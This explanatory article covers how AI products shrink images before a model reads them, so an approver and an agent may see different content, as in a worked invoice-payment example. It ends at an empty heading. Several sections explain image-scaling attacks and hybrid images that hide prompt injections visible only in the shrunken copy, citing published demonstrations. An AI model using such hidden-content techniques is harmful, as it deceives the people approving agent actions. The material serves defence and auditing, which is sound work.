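# When an approval screen shows one image and the AI model receives a smaller one

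## The person's image and the model's image

Many AI products accept images. A person uploads a scan, photograph or screenshot, and a model describes it, copies figures from it or acts on its contents. Software often shrinks the image before the model receives it, while the person still sees a larger version. This matters a good deal when someone has to approve a payment or an email based on the image, because text that is legible in one version may be missing from the other.

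### Pixels, and why products discard them

A digital image is a grid of coloured dots called pixels, and its resolution is the number of pixels available to show a given thing. Scanners state resolution in dots per inch (DPI). At 300 DPI, a scanned A4 page is 2480 pixels wide and 3508 high, or about 8.7 million pixels. Printers measure type in points, 72 to the inch, so 8-point type, a common size for footnotes, is about 33 pixels high in such a scan. Halving the image's width and height leaves each letter with a quarter as many pixels.

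One reason to shrink an image is to save money. Software usually divides the picture into small square patches, and each patch becomes a visual token, the unit that the model processes and the provider bills for. Anthropic's *Vision*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, gives the patch size as 28 × 28 pixels and the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens. At full size, the A4 scan would need 11,214 tokens, which would cost about 4.5 cents. After Anthropic shrinks it for that model, it needs 4,756 tokens, which cost about 1.9 cents. A firm that processes a million such pages a year would save about $26,000.

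Developers may also shrink images to reduce delay, and Anthropic advises those who want fast answers to resize images before uploading them. Each Claude model also has a maximum image size, and Anthropic's service shrinks larger images by default. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, takes an A4 scan at full size unless the developer picks a coarser setting. Whether a picture loses detail therefore depends on the model, the settings and any other software that handles it along the way.

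### Agents, tool calls and the approval step

A chatbot that misreads an invoice gives a wrong answer on a screen. The same mistake can do more harm when made by an AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal, often one that a user has stated in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among such tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

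AI models act through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a tool and fills in the details, or arguments, that the tool needs. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to outside software, and its *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as an example. The model selects a tool called "get_weather" and supplies "New York" as the location. The program around the model sends the request to a server, which returns a temperature, and the program passes it back to the model. A payment tool works the same way, with a payee, an account and an amount as its arguments. Because the program carries the request, it can stop and ask a person before sending it.

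The approval interface is the screen or command-line prompt where the agent asks for permission. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that programs show the arguments before the call goes out. It leaves the design of the screen to each product. In the simplest design, the agent presents a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes this design for a platform that runs scientific workflows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems that pause an agent for approval and finds that most ask about a single command or call at a time. A few let the person edit the arguments before approving, or attach comments.

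Approval screens vary widely in how much information they give a person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions on one of four interfaces. The barest, which the study calls conventional, left out the action's arguments, the policy that applied, the history of earlier actions and the consequence. The fullest showed all four. Even a screen that showed all four could leave out the document from which the agent took its figures, and the problem with images starts with that document.

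### One invoice, three images

For example, an accounts clerk scans a supplier's paper invoice at 300 DPI and uploads it to an AI assistant that can make payments. The printed total is €4,800. An 8-point footnote says that the supplier has already received a deposit of €1,200, to be deducted from the total. The clerk views the scan, the assistant reads its own copy and proposes a payment, and the clerk presses Approve.

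The source image is the file the scanner produced, before any resizing. It measures 2480 × 3508 pixels. The displayed image is what the clerk sees on her screen. It seldom matches the source image pixel for pixel, because a browser typically fits the page into a preview pane. In a pane 600 pixels wide, the footnote's type is 8 pixels high and looks like a grey smudge. When the clerk clicks to enlarge the page, she can read everything. Because the displayed image changes with the window, the zoom and the screen, an auditor who wants to know what the approver saw has to specify the moment.

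The model input image is the copy that the model processes after all resizing. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact resizing rule for the Claude models, so anyone can calculate the size of the invoice's model input image. The scale factor is the source width divided by the model input width. On models before Claude 4.7, the invoice becomes 924 × 1307 pixels, a scale factor of 2.68. On later models, it becomes 1623 × 2296 pixels, a scale factor of 1.53.

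| Copy of the invoice | Size in pixels | Height of the 8-point type |
|---|---|---|
| Source image | 2480 × 3508 | 33 pixels |
| Displayed image in a 600-pixel preview pane | 600 × 849 | 8 pixels |
| Displayed image, enlarged to full size | 2480 × 3508 | 33 pixels |
| Model input image, Claude models before 4.7 | 924 × 1307 | 12 pixels |
| Model input image, Claude 4.7 and later | 1623 × 2296 | 22 pixels |

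A higher-resolution scan does not necessarily give the model a larger image. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page scanned at only 130 DPI also ends up at 924 × 1307 pixels on the older models. If a clerk raises her scanner's setting from 130 to 300 DPI, she sees a much sharper page, but the assistant still receives one of the same size.

None of these figures proves that the assistant will miss the footnote. A model may be able to read type 12 pixels high if the print is crisp but not if it is faint, and models differ. If the assistant does miss it and proposes to pay €4,800, a clerk who compares the amount with the footnote will catch the error, but may not make that comparison if they assume the assistant read the same page. That assumption is easy to make because the invoice on the clerk's screen is legible. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026)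 found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see.

### In what sense the shrinking is silent

The providers document the downscaling. Anthropic publishes the code that computes the new size, and OpenAI warns developers that its service may resize images before analysis. The downscaling is silent because nobody tells the person who relies on the image. The clerk does not read developer documentation, and her screen does not show that the assistant received the page at 37 per cent of its width.

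The developer can miss the resizing too. Anthropic's service resizes an oversized image automatically unless the developer has asked for an error instead. Anthropic presents that option as a remedy for "silent drift", in which a team prepares its images at the right size, but a new image source or a change of model brings the resizing back with no visible failure. Pointing to the documentation is a fair answer to a charge of concealment, but it doesn't establish what the approver knew. It is hard to call her consent informed if she saw a different image from the one the model received.

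### Approving the invoice and approving the payment

The clerk approved an input when she uploaded the scan for the assistant to read, and an action when she pressed Approve to let it pay. A difference between the images undermines each approval in a different way.

A feature of the Model Context Protocol called sampling separates them neatly. It allows an outside server to ask the user's own program for an answer from a model. In the sequence that the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) lays out, the program first shows the user the request, which may include an image, and the user approves or changes it. Only then does the request go to the model. If the model responds with tool calls, the user reviews those in a further step before the server runs them. (The protocol's maintainers deprecated the feature in July 2026, though it stays in the specification for at least a year.)

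A person who approves an image is deciding that it may go to the model. They check the displayed image to make sure it is the right file, and perhaps that it contains no private data or suspicious text. If the model then receives an image with different readable content, the person has not checked what the model received.

When a person is asked to approve an action, the screen may correctly show the payee, account and amount to be judged, so the damage is indirect. The assistant will pay the €4,800 shown on the clerk's screen, but she believes it based that amount on the page she read, when it used a smaller copy without the footnote.

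In practice, many products ask the person only about the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a tension between user effort and security. It cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents, in which users often had to choose between repeated approvals and automated review that they could not inspect. Because every prompt takes attention, products commonly let an agent read without approval. The default in *PegasusAI Studio* requires approval to submit a workflow, but not to inspect events, read logs or query documentation. An agent under a similar policy might open an image in a folder without asking. It might also receive one from a tool, since the Model Context Protocol allows tools to return images. In either case, the person may not be shown an image, and may first learn of it when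 the agent proposes an action in response.

### Two directions of mismatch

For approval, a mismatch is a difference in readable content between the displayed image and the model input image. Two copies can differ in size without a mismatch. If the invoice's footnote is still legible at 924 pixels, for example, the clerk and the assistant can read the same content.

In the clerk's case, the person can read what the model cannot, and this can happen without anyone intending it. Anthropic cautions that resizing may make text less legible. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* gives the example of a handwritten insurance form, where the small email and telephone fields are among the details that tend to degrade first. People can also exploit the difference deliberately. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, suggests that dissidents could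 post images that look contentious to a person and harmless to an automated censor.

The model can also receive detail that the person cannot see. This can happen in the preview pane without anyone intending it. If the clerk never enlarges the page, she has 8 pixels for each line of the footnote and the assistant has 12 or 22, so the deposit may be legible to the assistant but not to her. Lohn remarks that people usually view images at a higher resolution than machine-vision systems use, though often at a lower one than the camera recorded. The first comparison is a decent rule of thumb, but it may not hold for a particular screen.

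Shrinking an image can also reveal content that was hard to see at full size. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on optical illusions with a shape or word hidden in the scene. The models missed the hidden content in the large originals but recognised it once the researchers shrank the pictures, much as a person might by stepping back.

An attacker can produce this effect deliberately with an image-scaling attack, which alters an image so that its content changes when software shrinks it. Lohn demonstrated this with a photograph of a sloth that became a shark at the size one image classifier used, and he credits Xiao and colleagues with discovering the technique in 2017. The attack made the classifier mislabel the picture, but when a model reads text and calls tools, the hidden content can be a prompt injection, meaning text in material given to the model that it follows as if it were the user's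 instruction. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, the security firm Trail of Bits reports using hidden prompt injections against several Google products, including a command-line tool that offered no preview and Vertex AI Studio, which kept showing the high-resolution image.

A clerk who reads the footnote and checks the amount can catch what the assistant missed. Reading more carefully helps much less against a crafted image. Lohn notes that someone who knows about the attack can zoom in and find a regular pattern of altered pixels, but the pattern does not show what the model will receive, and few accounts clerks inspect invoices for it.

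## How shrinking an image removes or reveals content

Software that shrinks an image uses a rule, called a resampling filter, to compute each pixel of the smaller image from pixels in the original. Filters differ in which original pixels they use and how much weight they give each one. These differences explain why the clerk's footnote can vanish from the assistant's copy and how an attacker can make text appear there.

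### Filling a smaller grid

Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, breaks ordinary resizing into four steps. For each pixel in the new image, the software finds where the pixel's centre would fall on the old image, collects the old pixels around that point, gives each a weight based on its position relative to the point, and adds up the weighted values.

The common filters differ in the middle two steps. In their textbook forms, nearest-neighbour copies the closest pixel. Bilinear blends a 2×2 block of pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones. Bicubic blends a 4×4 block, with weights that follow a smoother curve and become slightly negative toward the outside of the block, which keeps edges crisp. Area averaging gives equal weight to every pixel in the patch that the new pixel replaces.

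Consider a single row of eight pixels, on the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white:

200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200

A row of eight pixels with the values 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200 is a light grey line with two black dots. Shrinking it by a factor of 4 replaces each group of four pixels with one. The centre of each new pixel falls midway between the second and third pixels of its group, so nearest-neighbour sampling at the centre has to round to one of them. If it rounds to the third, both new pixels are 0 and the line turns black. Area averaging gives (200 + 200 + 0 + 200) ÷ 4 = 150 for each group, so the line turns mid-grey.

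| Filter | Pixels used in each group of four | New row |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, rounding to the third pixel | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour, rounding to the second pixel | 1 | 200, 200 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 100, 100 |
| Bicubic | 4, unequally | 87.5, 87.5 |
| Area averaging | 4, equally | 150, 150 |

The bicubic result is darker than the bilinear one, even though bicubic uses all four pixels. A common version of the bicubic filter gives the two middle pixels weights of 9/16 each and the two outer ones −1/16 each, so the black dot has a weight of 9/16, slightly more than the 1/2 it has under bilinear.

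The proportions are more extreme in two dimensions. At a scale factor of 4, nearest-neighbour keeps 1 pixel in 16. Suppose a 4 × 4 block is a uniform 200 and someone changes only the pixel that the filter keeps, from 200 to 0. The resulting pixel in the smaller image is black, but the original block's average drops only to 187.5, a change in shade that a person looking at the whole page would probably not notice.

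### The sampling theorem and aliasing

The black dots became a black line because the filter took its samples too far apart. Trail of Bits compares sampling to grabbing pieces of a moving patterned ribbon at regular intervals. If the pattern changes faster than the hand can grab, the pieces fit together into a pattern that was never on the ribbon.

The sampling theorem says how often is often enough. To reconstruct a repeating pattern, one needs at least two samples for each repetition of its finest detail. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, who analysed image scaling in these terms, write it as

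f_T ≥ 2 · f_max

where f_T is the sampling rate and f_max is the highest frequency in the signal, meaning the rate at which its finest detail repeats. Shrinking by a scale factor of 4 leaves one sample for every four source pixels, so the finest pattern that can survive is one that repeats every eight. The dots in the example repeat every four. Each sample therefore lands at the same point in the pattern, and the samples alone cannot distinguish a row of dots from a solid line.

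Such false patterns are called aliasing, and stripes are the classic example. If a picture has a stripe every five pixels and the software samples every fourth pixel, each sample falls one pixel earlier in the pattern than the one before. After 20 source pixels, the samples return to the same point in the pattern, so the reduced copy shows one broad stripe where the original had four.

Anti-aliasing prevents false patterns by blurring the image before sampling it, which removes detail too fine for the smaller grid. That detail is unreadable with or without anti-aliasing, because it either blurs into grey or turns into a false pattern.

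### Why small print goes first

Letters consist of fine detail. In the clerk's 300-DPI scan, the 8-point type is 33 pixels high, and a lower-case "e" is roughly half that. Its three horizontal strokes are 6 to 7 pixels apart. By the sampling theorem, keeping the strokes separate requires about two samples in that distance, so the largest scale factor that preserves the letter is a little over 3.

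Claude models from 4.7 onwards receive the invoice shrunk by a factor of 1.53, which is well within the limit. For earlier models the factor is 2.68, which is close to the limit. In the 600-pixel preview pane it is 4.13, and the "e" closes up, which is why the clerk saw a smudge. If the total is in 14-point type, its strokes are 1.75 times as far apart, and it stays legible at all three sizes. This is a problem for approvals because businesses tend to print amounts large and exceptions small, so shrinking can make an exception unreadable while the amount stays legible.

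These limits are only a guide, because the theorem concerns repeating patterns rather than a single "e" in a word, and a reader or a model can often guess the word from the rest. Guessing works less well for figures, because nothing else in the footnote shows whether the deposit was €1,200 or €1,700.

Punctuation is even easier to lose. Suppose a decimal point is a black square of 3 × 3 pixels on white paper, and the image is shrunk by a factor of 4 with area averaging. If the dot falls inside one 4 × 4 block, it becomes a single mid-grey pixel with a value of 112. If it straddles the corner where four blocks meet, it becomes four pale pixels, the darkest of them 191, which are hard to see against the paper. Nearest-neighbour sampling keeps the dot fully black in 9 of its 16 possible positions and drops it in the other 7. So the clerk's placement of the page on the scanner may determine whether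 the model receives a decimal point.

A model cannot recover detail that shrinking has removed. The groups 200, 200, 0, 200 and 200, 0, 200, 200 both average 150, so a model that receives 150 cannot determine which group it came from. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) presents pairs of whole images with this property. In one pair, based on a picture from a mathematics test set, one image has three marks and the other has two, but their shrunken versions are identical to the last bit. The paper proves that no model can do better than chance at telling the members of such a pair apart, however long it reasons and however many times it looks again. Such pairs also exist for area averaging at whole-number scale factors.

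Exact collisions should rarely happen by accident. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 resizing configurations that used bicubic filters, and their method could produce a colliding pair in 17 of them. All 17 had whole-number scale factors, and natural images seldom have a size that results in a whole-number factor. The clerk's factors of 1.53 and 2.68 are not whole numbers, so her footnote is more likely to lose most of its detail than all of it. Still, the result shows why asking the assistant to check the invoice again is a poor safeguard if it keeps working from the same copy.

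### Image-scaling attacks

In an image-scaling attack, an attacker uses the arithmetic behind this accidental loss to choose what the reduced copy will show. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) described the idea two years after the preprint that Lohn credits with the discovery. The paper dealt with image classifiers, many of which accepted only a small square image, often 224 × 224 pixels, so almost every picture had to be shrunk first. Its example was a photograph of a sheep that turned into a wolf when reduced to the classifier's input size. The attack misled four commercial image-recognition services.

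For the attack to work, the altered image must still look like the innocent original at full size, and its reduced copy must look like a target the attacker has chosen. Quiring and colleagues write these conditions as A ∼ S and scale(A) ∼ T, where S is the original, A is the altered image, T is the target and ∼ means "looks like". Either condition is easy to meet alone. An attacker who ignored the first could simply send the target, but anyone who looked at the file would see the target.

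An image can look normal at full size but show the model something else once shrunk because scaling filters weight pixels unequally. Quiring and colleagues identified this as the root cause of the attack. If a few source pixels determine the reduced copy, an attacker can use them to control what the model receives and leave the rest to keep the picture looking normal. Quiring and colleagues describe this as targeted aliasing. Accidental aliasing produces false patterns from whatever detail the picture already contains, but here the attacker adds that detail deliberately.

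How much room this gives depends on the scale factor and the width of the filter, meaning how many source pixels it covers in each direction. For a filter of width w and a scale factor of k, the share of source pixels that affect the result is at most

(w ÷ k)²

At a scale factor of 4, a filter one pixel wide uses 1/16 of the image's pixels, a filter two pixels wide uses a quarter, and a filter four pixels wide uses all of them. Quiring and colleagues showed how this affects an attack by hiding a picture of a cat in another image. With a filter width of 1, the cat was invisible at full size. At a width of 2 it began to show, and at 4 the attack required changing every pixel and failed. Lowering the scale factor had a similar effect. At about 1.3, the full-size image was an obvious mixture of the two pictures even with the narrowest filter.

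By this measure, current models leave less room for hidden content than the old classifiers did. Nearest-neighbour would use about 1 in 173 of the pixels in the clerk's scan to fill a 224-pixel square, but about 1 in 7 to fill the 924 × 1307 image that Claude models before 4.7 receive. This gives only limited protection, because whoever supplies the image chooses its size, and a larger image means a larger scale factor.

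Xiao and colleagues also point out that black content is hard to hide in a white picture, because the altered pixels show up as dark dots. An invoice is mostly white, so hiding content in it is harder than in a photograph. This gives some protection to an assistant that accepts only scanned documents, but much less to one that accepts any picture a supplier attaches.

The effect also depends on exact dimensions. The shark that Lohn hid in a picture of a sloth appeared clearly at 299 × 299 pixels, but at one pixel larger or smaller, traces of it remained only in the corners. He also added a boat that appeared at 224 × 224, so one file held three pictures for three sizes. An ordinary preview therefore proves little about what the model receives. If the preview pane is 600 pixels wide and the model's copy is 924 pixels wide, the preview may show no sign of an image hidden in the model's copy.

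Resizing can also change the preview a person sees. Xiao and colleagues showed that web browsers can reveal a hidden image when they shrink a picture to fit a page. They gave a hypothetical example in which two parties to a deal open the same scanned contract in different browsers and read different terms.

In an August 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig, Konrad Rieck, a co-author of *Adversarial Preprocessing*, said that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind. The Trail of Bits demonstrations described above came five years later.

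### Why the same filter name can mean different things

Software libraries implement filters of the same name differently, so a developer can't tell from the word "bilinear" in a configuration file exactly how an image will be shrunk. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries that many AI systems used at the time and recorded how wide each filter was. At a scale factor of 4, their findings work out as follows.

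| Filter | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 pixel | 1 pixel | 1 pixel |
| Bilinear | 2 pixels | 2 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Bicubic | 4 pixels | 4 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Area averaging | 4 pixels | 4 pixels | 4 pixels |

In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the bilinear and bicubic filters stayed the same width however much the image shrank. Pillow widened them in proportion to the scale factor. Since the widths apply in both directions, a bilinear filter at a scale factor of 4 drew on 4 source pixels in two of the libraries and on 64 in the third. (Lohn explained Pillow's resistance to attack differently, as the result of shrinking in several stages. Quiring and colleagues, who inspected the code, give the more convincing account.)

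The toy row shows why widening the filter helps. With a fixed width of 2, the black dot has half the weight in its group and the result is 100. With a width of 8, the dot's weight falls to a quarter and the new row is 150 and 143, close to what area averaging gives. The wider filter blurs away the detail that two pixels cannot represent, as the sampling theorem requires. It also makes an attack harder, because each new pixel depends on many old ones and neighbouring filters overlap, so changing the image to set one new pixel disturbs the next. To force a chosen result, the attacker has to change so much of the picture that a person can see the changes.

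A widened bilinear or bicubic filter still gives pixels near its centre more weight than those at its edge. Of the four methods, only area averaging removes this imbalance completely, but it is slower than nearest-neighbour and blurs the image somewhat.

The table describes versions from 2019, so a builder should check the installed version. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) notes that TensorFlow's resizing had changed substantially between versions. Some libraries also control anti-aliasing through a setting that a developer may never have changed. Libraries still differ, and in August 2025 Trail of Bits listed variations in their anti-aliasing and pixel alignment.

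Even nearest-neighbour, the simplest rule, can give different results in different libraries. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) used a specially made 6 × 6 test image that came out entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV because the two libraries round differently. Rounding also changes the result for the toy row, which turns black if the position is rounded to the third pixel and loses its dots if it is rounded to the second. On real photographs, according to the paper, the difference between libraries may be hard to see.

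A filter's behaviour can also depend on the image's dimensions. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, observe that OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect use nearest-neighbour whenever the scale factor is an odd whole number. At a scale factor of 3, for instance, the centre of each new pixel lands on the middle pixel of its group, so a narrow bilinear filter gives that pixel all the weight. An auditor who tests only one image size could easily miss this.

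Finally, Shocher points out that halving an image twice does not generally give the same result as quartering it once. The difference is drastic in the toy row. Nearest-neighbour resizing that rounds upwards halves the row to 200, 200, 200, 200 and then to 200, 200, but quartering it in one step gave 0, 0. Area averaging is an exception at whole-number factors and gives 150, 150 either way. An auditor who wants to predict the model input image therefore needs to know the library, its version and settings, the image's dimensions, and how many times the software resized it.

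### Hybrid images

Some images contain text that is readable only when the image is small, regardless of which pixels the resizing filter keeps. In a hybrid image, the fine detail shows one thing and the broad pattern of light and dark shows another. Up close, viewers mostly notice the detail. Shrinking the image removes the detail and leaves the broad pattern.

Another row of eight pixels shows the difference:

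60, 180, 60, 180, 120, 240, 120, 240

At full size, the stripes are the most striking feature, because brightness jumps by 120 from each pixel to the next. The right half is also lighter than the left by 60, but the stripes distract from this difference. Averaging the pixels in groups of four gives 120 on the left and 180 on the right, which removes the stripes and leaves only the step from dark to light. If thousands of such steps trace the outlines of letters, the reduced copy contains a legible word.

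Area averaging cannot remove this content. Averaging is a low-pass filter, which keeps broad variation and discards fine variation, and the word consists of broad variation. A wider filter, which greatly hinders image-scaling attacks, may even make the word easier to read. The effect also doesn't depend on shrinking the image to one exact size. The optical illusions in *SemVink*, which models recognised only after the researchers shrank them, seem to be examples of this kind of content.

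A person is more likely to notice the hidden content in a hybrid image than in an image-scaling attack, because they can see it in the full-size picture by stepping back from the screen or zooming out. But an approver checking the small print on an invoice has good reason to zoom in, which makes the hidden content harder to see.

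## Finding every resize between the file and the model

A scanned invoice may pass through several programs before it reaches the model, and any of them can shrink it. An auditor who reads only the provider's documentation will miss any earlier resizing, so the audit has to start with the file and follow it to the model.

### Tracing the image

1. List every stage that handles the image. A typical route runs from a camera or scanner to a browser or app, then perhaps to a command-line tool, the product's own server, the provider's API (the interface through which other software sends requests to the model) and finally the model.
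2. At each stage, record the image's width and height on arrival and on leaving, along with the file's format and its size in bytes.
3. Mark the stage that supplies the displayed image.
4. For each resize, write down who learns of it: the approver, only the developer, or nobody.
5. Note the model, the settings, the software versions and the date.

Step 3 matters because a resize before that point affects both the person and the model. If the clerk sets her scanner to 100 DPI, she and the assistant both get a poor page, which is a problem but not a mismatch. A resize on the model's side of that point changes only what the model receives.

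The size in bytes is worth recording because a program can compress an image more heavily without changing its dimensions. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression, especially when repeated, can make text hard to read, and advises developers to inspect the actual images they send.

Suppose the clerk's upload app limits the longer side of every image to 1,024 pixels but makes its preview from the original scan. The record for her invoice might look like this:

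| Stage | Size on arrival | Size on leaving | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Paper | 2480 × 3508 | The clerk, who chose 300 DPI |
| Upload app | 2480 × 3508 | 724 × 1024 | Nobody |
| Product's server | 724 × 1024 | 724 × 1024 | No resize |
| OpenAI's API, GPT-6 Astra at its default setting | 724 × 1024 | 724 × 1024 | No resize |

The overall scale factor is the product of the factors at each stage, here 3.43 × 1 × 1. The footnote's type is 10 pixels high when it reaches the model. Someone who checked only OpenAI's rules would correctly conclude that OpenAI had not shrunk the image, but might wrongly infer that the model received the scan at full size.

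The auditor will be unable to inspect some stages and should mark them as unknown, but the bill can sometimes narrow the possibilities. OpenAI divides an image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and bills 1.2 tokens per patch for GPT-6 Astra. The full scan would be billed as 10,296 tokens and the 724 × 1024 copy as 884, so a charge near the lower figure suggests an earlier resize. Small discrepancies are weaker evidence of a resize. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Documentation /docs/guides/images-vision*, a user complained that the company's calculator and the bill gave different token counts for GPT-5.2.

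### The published size rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish rules for image size. The rules below were current in early October 2026, and an auditor should check each company's page before relying on them.

Anthropic sets two limits for each model and shrinks an image to the largest size that meets both without changing its proportions. For Claude 4.7 and later, neither side may exceed 2,576 pixels and the image may use at most 4,784 visual tokens. For other Claude models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The number of tokens is

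⌈width ÷ 28⌉ × ⌈height ÷ 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, since a partly filled patch counts as a whole one. Reducing the invoice to a height of 2,576 pixels would satisfy the newer models' limit on sides, but the page would still need 66 × 92 = 6,072 tokens. Anthropic's service therefore reduces it to 1623 × 2296, which needs 58 × 82 = 4,756. According to Anthropic, the token limit determines the final size of nearly all photos and screenshots, and the limit on sides takes over only for elongated images.

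OpenAI's API lets developers set an image's detail level to low, high, original or auto. The default is auto, and its effect depends on the model. On GPT-5.4, auto behaves like high, which allows at most 2,048 pixels on the longer side and 2,500 patches. On GPT-6 Astra, it behaves like original, which keeps the image's dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels.

The low setting also varies by model. On GPT-6 Astra, it shrinks the image to fit within 512 × 512 pixels. On GPT-5.4, it allows 2,048 pixels and 6,144 patches, so the invoice comes out slightly larger at low than at high.

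At GPT-6 Astra's default setting, the API rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches. The clerk's 300-DPI scan needs 8,580, but the same page at 600 DPI would need about 34,000, so the API would reject it. If a developer fixed the error by switching to high, the model would receive a copy of about 1334 × 1888 pixels, with less detail than it gets from the 300-DPI scan at the default setting. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives a similar example for GPT-5.6, where the API rejects a 6000 × 6000 image at original but shrinks and accepts it at high. OpenAI advises using high only for tasks that need neither the original resolution nor precise coordinates.

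Google states its limits only in tokens. Google's *Media resolution* lists the budget for an image on Gemini 3 models as 280 tokens at low, 560 at medium, 1,120 at high and 2,240 at ultra-high. The default is also 1,120, so changing the setting from the default to high doesn't increase an image's budget. A second version of *Media resolution*, written for a different programming interface, also covers Gemini 2.5, where low is 64 tokens. Neither version gives the dimensions of the resized image. An auditor can't calculate the size of the model input image from these budgets, or compare them directly with Anthropic's, without knowing how many pixels a Google token covers.

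### The invoice and a screenshot under these rules

The published formulas give these results for the clerk's 2480 × 3508 scan. OpenAI's sizes may be off by a pixel or so because of rounding.

| Model and setting | Model input image | Scale factor | Pixels kept | Height of 8-point type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1623 × 2296 | 1.53 | 43% | 22 pixels |
| Other Claude models | 924 × 1307 | 2.68 | 14% | 12 pixels |
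| GPT-6 Astra, auto or original | Not resized | 1 | 100% | 33 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1334 × 1888 | 1.86 | 29% | 18 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 362 × 512 | 6.85 | 2% | 5 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, auto or high | 1334 × 1888 | 1.86 | 29% | 18 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, low | 1448 × 2048 | 1.71 | 34% | 19 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, original | Not resized | 1 | 100% | 33 pixels |
| GPT-5.1, auto or high | 768 × 1086 | 3.23 | 10% | 10 pixels |
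| Gemini 3, any setting | Not published | – | – | – |

GPT-5.1 follows an older rule. The API first fits the image into a 2,048 × 2,048 pixel square. If the shorter side is still over 768 pixels, the API then shrinks the image until that side is 768. The scale factor of 3.23 is close to the point at which the strokes of a small "e" start to merge.

An agent that operates a computer works from screenshots instead of scans. The next table covers a 3840 × 2160 pixel screenshot, the size of a 4K display. It assumes the screen shows part of the invoice at full size, so the footnote is again 33 pixels high before any resizing.

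| Model and setting | Model input image | Scale factor | Pixels kept | Height of 8-point type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 1.49 | 45% | 22 pixels |
| Other Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 2.64 | 14% | 13 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, auto or original | Not resized | 1 | 100% | 33 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 2104 × 1184 | 1.83 | 30% | 18 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 288 | 7.50 | 2% | 4 pixels |
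| GPT-5.4, auto, high or low | 2048 × 1152 | 1.88 | 28% | 18 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, original | Not resized | 1 | 100% | 33 pixels |
| GPT-5.1, auto or high | 1365 × 768 | 2.81 | 13% | 12 pixels |
| Gemini 3, any setting | Not published | – | – | – |

An image that isn't resized can be harder to read than one that is. An A4 page scanned at 130 DPI measures 1075 × 1520 pixels, and Claude 4.7 and later models receive it whole. Its 8-point type is only 14 pixels high because the scanner recorded no more detail. The 300-DPI scan loses more than half its pixels when resized for the same models, but its type is still 22 pixels high. With the 130-DPI page, however, the clerk approving it sees the same coarse image that the model receives.

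### Clicks and boxes in the wrong place

Resizing also affects how software interprets positions in the image. When an agent needs to press a button, Claude gives the button's position in pixels from the top-left corner of the model input image. The program around the model then has to convert that position to a place on the real screen. If the program has the wrong dimensions for the model input image, the click misses the button.

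For example, suppose an agent uses one of the older Claude models on a 1920 × 1080 screen. The token limit reduces the screenshot to 1456 × 819, but a developer who considered only the limit on sides would assume 1568 × 882. A button in the middle of the screen is 960 pixels from the left edge, which becomes 728 in the model input image. If the model locates the button perfectly, the program computes

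728 × 1920 ÷ 1568 ≈ 891

and clicks about 69 pixels too far to the left. The same mistake puts the click about 39 pixels too high. If two buttons sit side by side, this could be enough to press the wrong one.

The error grows with distance from the top-left corner, from almost zero there to 137 pixels at the right-hand edge, so a developer who tests the agent on a menu at the top left may not notice it. High-density displays add another conversion because the operating system may treat a 3840 × 2160 pixel screen as 1920 × 1080 when it places the pointer.

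Wrong coordinates can also mislead an approver directly. A product might draw a box on the scan to show where the assistant found an amount. According to Anthropic, the most common cause of misaligned coordinates is overlooking that the token limit can shrink an image even when both sides are within the side-length limit. This happens to the 130-DPI page on the older models, which receive it at 924 × 1307. If the program assumes that the page wasn't resized, it draws every box 14 per cent too close to the top-left corner. A box meant for a footnote 1,430 pixels down the page would appear about 200 pixels too high, and the clerk would check the wrong line.

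Padding can cause a smaller error. Anthropic adds blank pixels at the right and bottom until each side is a multiple of 28, so a 924 × 1307 image becomes 924 × 1316. A program that uses the padded height to convert coordinates would misplace a box at the foot of the clerk's 300-DPI scan by 24 pixels, about three-quarters of the height of her footnote's type.

Where the resize happens depends partly on the tool. Anthropic's API rejects oversized screenshots that an application returns through the company's computer-use and browser-use toolsets, so the developer's own program has to shrink them. The auditor then needs to find the resize in that program and check that the program uses the same dimensions when it converts the click coordinates.

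### Resizing inside chat apps and coding tools

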